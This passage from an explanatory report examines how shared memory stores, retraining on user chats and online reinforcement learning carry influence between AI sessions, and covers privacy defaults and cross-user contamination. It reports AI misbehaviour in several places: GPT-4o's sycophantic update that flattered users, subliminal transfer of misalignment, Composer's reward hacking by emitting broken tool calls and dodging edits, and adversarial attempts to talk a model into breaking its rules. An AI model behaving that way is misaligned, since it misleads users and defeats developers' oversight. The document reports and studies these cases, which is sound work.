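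The swap matters for deciding what belongs to one system. With Claude's finished store, Mistral reached 28.9%, higher than Claude's own rate with the policy library alone. A definition that counted only sessions with the same weights would miss this link between Claude's sessions and Mistral's, although Claude's store improved Mistral's results more than anything from Mistral's own sessions did. The comparison with Mistral's own store is somewhat unfair, because that store started empty and Claude's was complete from the first task.

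### Learning from other people's sessions

The banking experiment compared agents with a store to agents without one, so it did not test whether notes from other people's sessions help users who already have their own notes. Hu and colleagues studied this with ShareMem, a system that keeps each user's preferences private but puts general procedures in a shared pool. For example, the shared pool might hold an instruction to check the user's naming convention before writing code, while the convention itself stays in that user's own memory.

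They tested the system on recordings of real websites, where an agent has to choose the right element on a page and the right action at each step. They divided the tasks among 20 simulated users, and at first no user had experience with the websites in their own test tasks. Access to other users' procedures then raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model, beyond what agents gained from their own users' experience with other sites.

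The benefit of sharing disappeared as users gained relevant experience of their own. For one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, sharing added 4.1 points when users had no experience with the websites in their tasks, 1.3 points when they had experience with the right website for about half the tasks, and practically nothing when they had it for nearly all of them. So a shared store may add little for someone who does the same work every day, and considerably more for a new employee or for tasks that each person does rarely.

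The quality of the notes made an even larger difference. In the original test, the procedures came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with records of the agents' own attempts, including the mistakes, the advantage of sharing fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. In another experiment, the agents started without notes and kept only attempts that were at least half right. Sharing then added 0.7 to 3.1 points, with larger gains when the standard for keeping an attempt was stricter. Agents can therefore learn from each other without human demonstrations, but sharing may not help them much if every attempt is kept.

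A small store can work better than a large one. On a set of coding tasks, ShareMem edited and merged the procedures in its shared pool, leaving between 1 and 40. A version that only added new entries ended up with 462 to 493, and its agents did worse. Many of these entries repeated each other, and the context had room for only five. The number of bits in a store is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it connects sessions.

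### When one wrong entry reaches everyone

In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent released a beta of Team Memory, a shared memory store. According to Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, the store holds four kinds of content: memories from chats, procedures from completed work, pages made from documents, and an index of how the parts of a program depend on each other. A developer can give market reports to a research agent and the index to a programming agent, so the two don't read the same material.

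Each item is private, open to the team, restricted to certain users or agents, or assigned to one particular agent. New items are private until someone shares them. These settings control who can read an item, but they don't ensure that it is correct. If an agent records the wrong deadline in a personal memory, one user gets wrong reminders until she notices. In a team store, the error can reach colleagues who never saw the session it came from. Kerner found that Tencent's documentation covers ownership and versions but describes no process for correcting a fact that other agents have already used, or for deciding between two contradictory memories.

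An entry can also be right for one person and wrong for others. Yang and colleagues call the resulting errors unintentional cross-user contamination. In their example, a hospital employee asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that she means the past 12 months, which the agent saves. When a colleague later asks about last year and means the calendar year, the agent uses the saved meaning and returns the wrong number.

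To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions by hand, covering the meaning of terms, the treatment of data (such as rounding costs) and the order of steps in a task. They gave an agent related tasks from other users, once with the earlier session in the store and once without it. This is close to the test for a link between sessions, but they counted only harmful changes. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and chose only tasks it could solve without the earlier session.

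On questions about two hospital databases, the earlier session caused errors in 60% and 71% of runs. In a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent could see the whole message history, the earlier session caused errors in 57% of runs. These results show that an agent often fails to recognise where a note stops being valid, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The conventions and tasks were chosen to conflict, so the rates do not estimate how often users of a real store would get wrong answers.

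Yang and colleagues then had a model remove personal preferences and local conventions from each session before it was saved. This cleaning reduced the error rate in the Slack workspace from 57% to 6%. It worked less well for the hospital databases, where the rates fell from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%. The store there also contained program code, and the cleaning step could delete the sentence asking for rounded costs but leave the rounding command in the saved code, which the agent then copied. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures in one of these databases were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so a user would have had no obvious reason to check them.

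Hu and colleagues also looked for this kind of error in a version of their system that let agents read other users' preferences. The software labelled each preference with its owner and told the agent not to let it override the current user's wishes. The researchers examined failed tasks in which the agent had seen such preferences, and attributed a failure to another user's preference only if a model judged three times in a row that the preference had caused it. They found 235 such cases among 6,809 failures in service tasks and 166 among 4,904 in coding tasks, about 3.4% in each. The rate is much lower than in the hospital tests, largely because Hu and colleagues examined all such failures instead of choosing tasks that conflicted with a stored convention. It also varied by model, reaching 10.7% for Gemma 4-26B on the coding tasks.

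Labels identified whose preferences the agents were reading, but some agents still used the wrong ones. ShareMem avoids this by giving an agent no access to other users' preferences, and it also performed better on average than the version that shared everything. If a provider wants to keep part of a store separate, restricting what the software can retrieve seems more dependable than instructing the model to ignore that part.

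A shared store can also expose information without causing wrong answers. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests agents in 265 workplace scenarios where they have to complete a task without passing private details to the wrong people. To schedule a meeting, for instance, an agent needs to know that an employee is busy between 10 and 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. The agents had private memories, a shared one or both. Memory made them better at using only the information appropriate for the task, but more information reached users who should not have had it. Giving each user a separate agent with access only to that user's data reduced the leaks considerably, mostly because the agents shared less information overall. They also completed fewer tasks correctly.

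## Periodic retraining on users' conversations

A note in a memory store affects only the sessions that can read it. Retraining changes the weights, so it can carry something from one person's conversation to everyone who uses the next version of the model, including people who never turned memory on. It also takes much longer than saving a note, because the developer has to collect and clean conversations, train a new version and test it before anyone's answers change.

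### From the chat log to the training data

OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, it is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off, but this protects only new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, for example with a thumbs-up, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. While the setting is on, OpenAI may also train on the memories ChatGPT stores about a user, so a profile compiled from many chats can enter the training data along with the chats themselves.

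The company then has to keep the conversation until it is needed for training. Software deletes old chats on a schedule that people set. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives a default of 18 months, which users can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. A conversation from 2026 could therefore help train a version of Claude that comes out in 2031.

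Before training, software removes some of the personal information. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyses 28 policies and help pages from six American developers. Only Microsoft listed specific details that it strips from chats, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. Even thorough filtering would leave gaps, because a description of the flat and the dispute with the landlord might identify the woman without her name. The paper also cites interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta and routinely saw identifiable information. The reporters who interviewed them identified at least one user.

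Both people and software select and improve the data. Meta removes duplicates and low-quality content. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, who judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, and keeps them for up to three years even if the user deletes their copy.

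### Text and ratings

A developer can use the landlord conversation as text or as a source of ratings. If it is used as text, training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write something similar. Developers do this in supervised fine-tuning, where they train the model on good answers written by people or other models. A Gemini reviewer's improved answer could be one of these.

Developers use ratings to train the model through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No user is present to rate these new answers, so developers usually train a second model to predict what users would have thought of them. A thumbs-up carries only one bit of information and no facts about the topic discussed, but millions of ratings together can still teach the second model what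 sort of answer people like.

Software does the training, but people choose the scores, known as reward signals, and decide how much each one counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

OpenAI then tests the candidate model. Automated tests measure skills such as mathematics and programming, safety tests check for dangerous answers, and experienced employees talk to the model to see whether anything seems wrong. If the results are good, a small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. People ultimately decide whether to release it.

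### What the companies collect by default

The defaults differ mainly between personal and business accounts:

| Company | Training on personal chats | How a user can prevent it | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default | Change the setting or use a temporary chat | Off unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Requires the user's permission, which she has to give or refuse | Refuse permission or use an incognito chat | Off by default, except for feedback |
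| Google | On while "Keep activity" is on | Turn it off or use a temporary chat | Work and school accounts may have other terms |
| Meta | On | Delete the chat before Meta trains on it | Off for Llama API customers |

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had opted in. It changed this on 28 August 2025 with *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow training. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Permission covers new chats and any old ones they resume. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues describe it as a move from opt-in to opt-out and conclude that all six developers now train on chats by default. The January and July 2026 changes summarised in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* left the choice in place.

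Refusing permission for training doesn't block every use of a conversation. Under the consumer rules in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models that detect misuse. If a detection model learns from such a conversation to block a certain kind of request, the conversation could affect another user's session without changing Claude's weights. Google's settings likewise do not control its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. If a Gemini user has turned "Keep activity" off but sends feedback, Google collects up to 24 hours of her recent chats along with the feedback.

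Meta gives its users the least control. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on Europeans' conversations with Meta AI, and that they could object to the use of their public data. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta let only people in Brazil and Europe opt out of training, although it would not use deleted chats in future training. PolitiFact still found no general opt-out in November 2025.

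OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business data from training by default, but the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows training on chats that a customer reports as feedback. Meta promises in its *Llama API Data Commitments* not to train on what developers send through the API. But if a shop uses Meta's AI to answer its customers, Meta may use the customers' messages to improve its AI.

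These rules control whether a user's own conversations are used for training, not whether the model has learned from other people's. A law firm on a business plan contributes nothing by default, but the model it uses may have learned from millions of consumers. In that case, influence runs only from the consumers' sessions to the firm's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

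The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including fresher data and better use of memory. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

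An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal prefers a careful answer and users prefer a flattering one:

| Score | Careful answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

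Once the ratings count for more than a third of the total, training favours flattery. No user asked for this, and each may have done no more than rate a pleasant answer to a question about her own life.

OpenAI released the model after its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results from users. Those results had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both depended on what people liked at the time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

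By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the problem by altering the context of every session. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

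The episode is good evidence that ratings from some sessions can influence answers to people who never rated anything, but it doesn't show how large that influence was. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare the full update with one without the ratings. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

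Going back to an old checkpoint removes everything the new version learned, useful or not. A user has no comparable way to withdraw her own conversation from a finished model. Deleting a chat can keep it out of future training, but as King and colleagues point out, a company may go on using models that have already learned from it.

### Habits, facts and memorised text

Retraining passes on broad habits easily because many conversations push the model in the same direction. These habits include sycophancy, the length and tone of answers, and the model's willingness to discuss a subject.

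A model can also learn facts from retraining. If thousands of people discuss a new railway line, a model trained on their chats may learn that it exists. It is much less likely to learn a fact from a single conversation, since the training data may mention it only once. Repetition likewise makes the model more likely to learn users' mistakes, unless a reviewer or a filter removes them.

Models occasionally memorise a passage and later reproduce it word for word. This is most likely when the text appears many times in the training data, so removing duplicates lowers the risk. Developers also try to prevent models from repeating private information. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) says that the company tunes its models to be less likely to repeat such information in answers to other people. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data even if someone asks for it, and OpenAI's *Training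 data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says that people can ask for certain personal information to be removed from ChatGPT's answers. These measures affect what the model writes and do not necessarily remove the information from its weights. Every user's sessions run on the same weights, so information stored there is not confined to one account the way personal memory is.

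### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cleaning the data may also miss traits that no reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. They transmitted animal preferences and misalignment, meaning a tendency towards harmful behaviour, through numbers, program code and written reasoning.

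van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with animals and numbers:

1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and think about it all the time.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, producing 30,000 samples.
3. A filter rejected anything that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 samples.
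4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

The preference often passed to the student, and the effect was even stronger in an extension to politicians. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the comparison student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. Inspecting the lists of numbers would have done little to reveal the preference, since a simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

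The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two other studies in which the effect appeared brittle.

Cloud and colleagues attributed subliminal learning to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs then moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, which can also give the student the teacher's preference. They found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that a shared base was necessary.

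In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that it isn't, although it helps a great deal. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in the comparison group. The first three rows below are for versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, and the last row pairs Pythia with OLMo, which has a different design.

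| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues were testing whether transfer can happen at all, so the shares do not predict how often it would happen in a commercial model, which may be hundreds of times larger. They also found that part of the signal was in how often particular numbers appeared. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number as often as the teacher had, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%.

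Chat logs consist largely of the model's own answers, and a developer may well train the next version from the same base. Subliminal learning is strongest under those conditions. In the replication, the teacher's preference came from an instruction in its context rather than from a change to its weights. So in principle, something a user told the model could reach other users through training on answers that never mention it.

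This seems unlikely to happen in practice with one person's preferences. All 10,000 samples came from a teacher with the same instruction, whereas a real chat log mixes the contexts of millions of people who love different animals. A trait in the old version's weights is more likely to be passed on, because it can influence every answer in the log. But a trait that passes from version to version is mainly a common cause, since it would be there regardless of what any particular user said.

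### How retraining connects sessions

Retraining affects everyone who uses the new version. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, according to an OpenAI figure that King and colleagues cite, and the faulty GPT-4o update took two days to roll out. Most of the delay between a conversation and its effect on users comes before the release. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, or one about every ten weeks, and a conversation that came too late for one update could not affect the model until the next one at the earliest.

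One user's share of the data is tiny. Two weeks of conversation from an average student in the study by Jain and colleagues would make up one part in 29 million of a dataset of one trillion tokens, and OpenAI's datasets contain several trillion. The student's influence could be larger if the developer uses her chats for fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. In one of the experiments by Tang and colleagues, a few hundred different texts, each used several times, transferred about 90% as much of a preference as 20,000 texts did. But those texts all came from training towards the same preference, whereas real users want different things. Retraining therefore tends to keep what many users have in common and lose what is peculiar to one.

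Periodic retraining is a poor way to pass on a particular discovery, which a session can leave for the very next one in a short note. Retraining may leave no trace of the discovery in the model unless many other sessions made it too, or the developer deliberately selected successful runs for training.

Retraining also lets a session affect sessions that run on a later version of the model, but not those running on the same version at the same time. The 5 million simultaneous sessions that would fill Aguirre's cap in the worked example could all contribute to the same future model, but they could not build on one another's work while they run. This separation depends on the delay between versions, and it weakens if a developer updates the weights within hours. Whether the computation behind those sessions should count towards the training of the next version is a separate question.

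## Updating a served model's weights within hours

Online learning cuts the delay between versions of a model from weeks or months to hours. The developer collects data from sessions as they happen, uses it to update the weights, deploys the new checkpoint and repeats the process. One person's morning session can then change the answers that other people get in the afternoon.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, does this with two models. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out longer programming tasks.

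### How Cursor Tab learns from its users

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next action whenever she types a character or moves her cursor. If it shows a suggestion, she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a great deal of data about which suggestions people accept and reject.

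Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Tab should show nothing when the code so far gives no clue to what the programmer wants. GitHub Copilot, a similar product, had a separate filter for this in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changes Tab's weights so that the model produces fewer bad suggestions.

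It uses reinforcement learning, with rewards that come directly from what users do. In a simplified version of Cursor's scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive if the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so the model does best by showing only the first. Cursor could set a different threshold, c, by giving 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection. In practice, the reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code and suggest more edits there.

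To turn rewards into changes to the weights, Cursor uses a method called the policy gradient. A policy is a model's way of choosing what to do. In standard notation, the formula is:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

- θ stands for the weights, and J(θ) is the average reward that a model with those weights earns.
- s is the situation, here the state of the user's code.
- a is the model's action, such as showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing.
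- π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the model chooses a in situation s.
- R(s, a) is the reward for that choice.
- ∇ gives the change to the weights that makes a quantity grow fastest.
- E is an average over many situations and over the model's own choices in them.

The term ∇ log π(a | s; θ) is the change to the weights that would make a suggestion more likely. After an acceptance, training moves the weights in that direction. After a rejection, it moves them a third as far in the opposite direction, because the reward is −0.25 instead of 0.75. Cursor can average these changes over a large sample of suggestions without knowing how likely any of them was to be accepted.

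The average has to cover choices made by the model that Cursor is training. Suppose the old checkpoint showed a suggestion in 80% of the situations where it was possible, and the new one shows it in 10%. Data from the old checkpoint would contain that suggestion eight times too often and no reactions to suggestions that only the new checkpoint makes. To get data from the current model, called on-policy data, Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users and see how they react.

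Frequent releases are therefore part of the training method. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. At 400 million requests a day, each step can draw on 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate is 28% higher. Given the same opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changes, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Nearly all the improvement comes from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected, so the information users passed on to each other was mainly about when Tab should not make a suggestion.

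### Composer and its five-hour cycle

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, which edits files and runs commands for the user. Developers usually train such agents in simulated programming environments. These can reproduce a computer quite well, but simulating the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the results is much harder. Training on real use avoids this problem, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

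Each cycle has four steps:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and software turns their reactions into rewards. One cycle draws on billions of tokens.
2. Training calculates how to adjust all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
4. If the results are good, Cursor puts the checkpoint into service.

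The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. Users get them through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

Cursor also ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users at the same time. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and answers arrived 10.3% faster. These improvements are modest, and Cursor didn't report how many users or checkpoints were involved. They are still useful evidence because they measure what people did with the code rather than how the model scored on a test.

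### Two habits that spread to everyone

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. Cursor found two cases in Composer. In both, the model learned a bad habit from some users' sessions, and the habit could reach other users through the updated weights.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any example with a broken tool call, so those attempts didn't receive the negative reward that failed attempts normally did. Training therefore made broken calls more likely on tasks where Composer would probably have failed. A programmer with a difficult bug could get a useless command because of how Cursor had scored other people's sessions earlier that day. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

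In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions were useful, since an agent should ask when the instructions are ambiguous. But the reward never made asking less attractive than editing, and the share of answers with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

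Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when a model is trained on real users than in a simulation. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain. As they note, this is true only if the reward captures what users want. Ratings from real users probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic, for example.

Fast updates make some mistakes easier to undo. If Cursor notices a fault straight away, it can return to the previous checkpoint and lose only about five hours of learning. If Cursor takes a week to notice, more than 30 later checkpoints may contain the fault, and going back would also remove whatever the model had learned correctly since then.

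The cycle could slow down as agents improve. Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works in the background may get feedback only every few hours. That feedback should be more informative, because the user judges finished work, but the model would take longer to learn from it.

### How much information an update can carry

An accept or reject decision carries at most one bit. If every one of Tab's 400 million daily requests led to such a decision, the total would be:

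400 million bits ÷ 8 = 50 million bytes, or 50 megabytes a day.

The real amount is lower because Tab shows nothing in response to many requests, and because a decision carries less than one bit when one outcome is more likely than the other. If users accepted 30% of suggestions, for example, each decision would carry about 0.88 bits. Even the full 50 megabytes would be 1/4,000 the size of the example model's 100 billion 16-bit weights.

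This limit covers the rewards alone. Suppose an observer knows the old weights, every user's code, every suggestion and all the random choices in the training process, but not which suggestions people accepted. With n decisions there are 2^n possible combinations, so the update can produce at most 2^n different sets of new weights, which is what it means for the rewards to carry at most n bits.

A real update also depends on the code and the suggestions, which the observer in this example already knew. In the policy gradient formula, the reward is a single number multiplied by a term with a separate value for every weight in the model. That term depends on the situation s (here, the code) and the action a (the suggestion). The reward determines whether the update makes that action more or less likely in that situation.

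Suppose a programmer's file contains the name of an unreleased product, and Tab suggests the name again further down. If she accepts, training makes the name more likely in similar code. Her decision carried one bit, but the training example also contains the name from her file. The 50-megabyte limit does not rule out the model suggesting that name to another programmer, though he would probably need to write very similar code first, and one example has little influence on a large batch.

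The text sets a much higher limit. At up to 16.6 bits per token, as in the estimate for memory notes, a billion tokens can carry about 2 gigabytes, and Composer's cycles use billions of tokens. Most of that information never reaches the weights, because ordinary code is fairly predictable and training averages over many users. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say that training needs large batches to make progress. Averaging over a large batch reduces the noise, but it also reduces the influence of any one session.

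### Turning notes into weights

Cursor's method needs a reward for each action, but users often respond in words. A comment such as "the date is wrong, and please keep it shorter" contains far more information than a rejection. Several research methods from 2026 are designed to use this information. Most rely on distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Here the teacher is usually the same model as the student, with extra information in its context.

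Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, apply it to text-based games. The procedure works in rounds:

1. The model plays a game without being given the rules, and the software records its moves and the game's text responses.
2. The same model reads these records one after another and writes a list of lessons about the likely rules and good strategies.
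3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gets the lessons in its context. The student gets only the game. Training adjusts the student's weights until its choices resemble the teacher's.
4. The student plays the next round, and the process starts again.

In slightly simplified notation, training minimises:

L(θ) = E[ KL( student(· | x; θ) ‖ teacher(· | e, x) ) ]

Here x is the game so far and e is the list of lessons. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The software calculates it for each token of the student's answer and averages the results. If training succeeds, the student plays as if it had read the lessons, although they are no longer in its context. The lessons then link sessions through the weights instead of the context, and they affect every session that uses the new checkpoint.

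In the game Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a small grid without falling into a hole, the smallest model won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with its own lessons in context, and 31.1% after training. With lessons from a larger model, it won only 22.7% after training. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a different model improved from 7.5% to 21.4% with lessons, but only to 7.8% when the teacher received the raw records instead. These are very simple games with clear outcomes, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with millions of users who want different things.

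In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) update a model while it is in service. They leave its original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of additional weights that modifies the model's behaviour. One chip runs the model while another trains the adapter on recent conversations, and the system loads each new version into the running service.

CLaaS keeps conversations in a buffer and uses each one for several updates, so some of its data comes from older weights. It corrects for this by multiplying each example by the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones. In the earlier example, where a suggestion became eight times rarer, this factor would be 1/8. CLaaS also limits how much the factor can affect an update. With one training method, performance improved when conversations stayed in the buffer for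 up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

The test had 100 scenarios in which an attacking model tried to talk a defending model into breaking its rules, and the attacker adapted as the defender improved. Without any learning, the defender resisted in 27.2% of cases. Adding examples from earlier scenarios to its context did not help (24.1%). The best version of CLaaS, which also used a teacher with access to feedback, reached 75.2%. An automatic checker supplied the rewards, which is a considerable advantage over having to guess whether users are satisfied.

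### Which feedback should change the model for everyone

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, deal with a problem that also affects shared notes: a request can be right for one user and wrong for the next. Their system, SLIFT, splits each message into separate points and sorts them into three groups:

- **Fix:** something every good answer to the original task needs, such as a corrected fact.
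- **Spec:** a compatible preference that a good answer could do without, such as an analogy from the kitchen.
- **Null:** anything that gives no reliable guidance for the task, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

SLIFT trains two adapters on the same frozen model. The first learns from the Fix points and changes the model's default answers. The second learns from the Spec points. It reads the task and the draft answer and either leaves the draft unchanged or suggests a change. Null points have no positive effect on either adapter.

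In feedback from real conversations, only 18 to 19% of the points were Fixes, depending on which model sorted them. About 43% were preferences, and 38% were useless for training. If this is typical, a company that trained on all feedback in the same way would turn many personal preferences into defaults. When Li and colleagues put Fix and Spec points through the same adapter, one model's average score on MemoryBench, a test with simulated users, fell from 53.2 to 51.1.

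Real feedback was also less informative than simulated feedback, and was fully usable in only 50% of real tasks, compared with 97% of simulated ones. After training on real feedback, the same model gained about 3.8 percentage points on a test of following instructions, but its answers to new questions from real users improved by only about one point. Most of the experiments used logs collected in advance. In one online test with two rounds of simulated feedback, the second update improved the model further.

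### Google's "sleep" framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's life into two phases. While awake, the model stores new information in parts that change quickly. During sleep, it receives little or no new input, and training moves that information into parts that change slowly.

Sleep has two stages. In the first, the model activates previously unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the fast-changing parts have learned. In the second, called dreaming, the model generates its own practice data and trains on it. OpenAI and Anthropic also use the word "dreaming", but for processes that rewrite notes, while Google's version changes the weights.

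One experiment gave the model facts from 200 text passages and then asked questions about them without showing the passages. The original model answered 31.9% correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this only to 32.0%. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes an earlier method, SEAL, which lets a model generate its own training data. SEAL reached 43.2%. The best version of sleep reached 46.2%, but only 36.2% without dreaming, so most of the gain came from dreaming's practice data.

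The main results of the four methods come from different tests, so they show how much each model improved and do not rank the methods:

| Method | Where it stores what it learns | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Experiential Learning | The model's weights | Frozen Lake games won | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| CLaaS | One adapter | Attacks resisted | 27.2% | 75.2% |
| SLIFT | Two adapters | MemoryBench score, Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 55.9 |
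| Sleep | Newly activated weights | Questions about 200 passages | 31.9% | 46.2% |

### Forgetting old skills and keeping old facts

A model stores its skills in overlapping sets of weights, so a change that improves one skill can damage another. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as losing proficiency on old tasks while learning new ones. In an online service, every user would get the damaged version at once. An update based on a busy day of web programming could make the model worse for someone who writes software for medical devices.

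IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the usual remedies into three types: mixing old data into the training, restricting changes to important weights, and adding new capacity for new skills. CLaaS reuses recent conversations, SLIFT penalises its first adapter for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, and the sleep framework activates new weights. Dong and colleagues found that training on the student's own answers also helps. Their model kept nearly all its ability to follow general instructions, while training on the teacher's answers reduced that ability.

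These remedies partly work. In the CLaaS test, the best version lost an average of 4.2 percentage points on earlier scenarios, compared with 8.9 for the model that relied on examples in its context. Behrouz and colleagues taught a model to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With three stages of consolidation, it translated nearly as well as when it had learned only one of them. Ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting in at least one language.

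*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions improved its finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only SDFT, a distillation method, finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. Retaining everything is also a problem, because some knowledge goes out of date.

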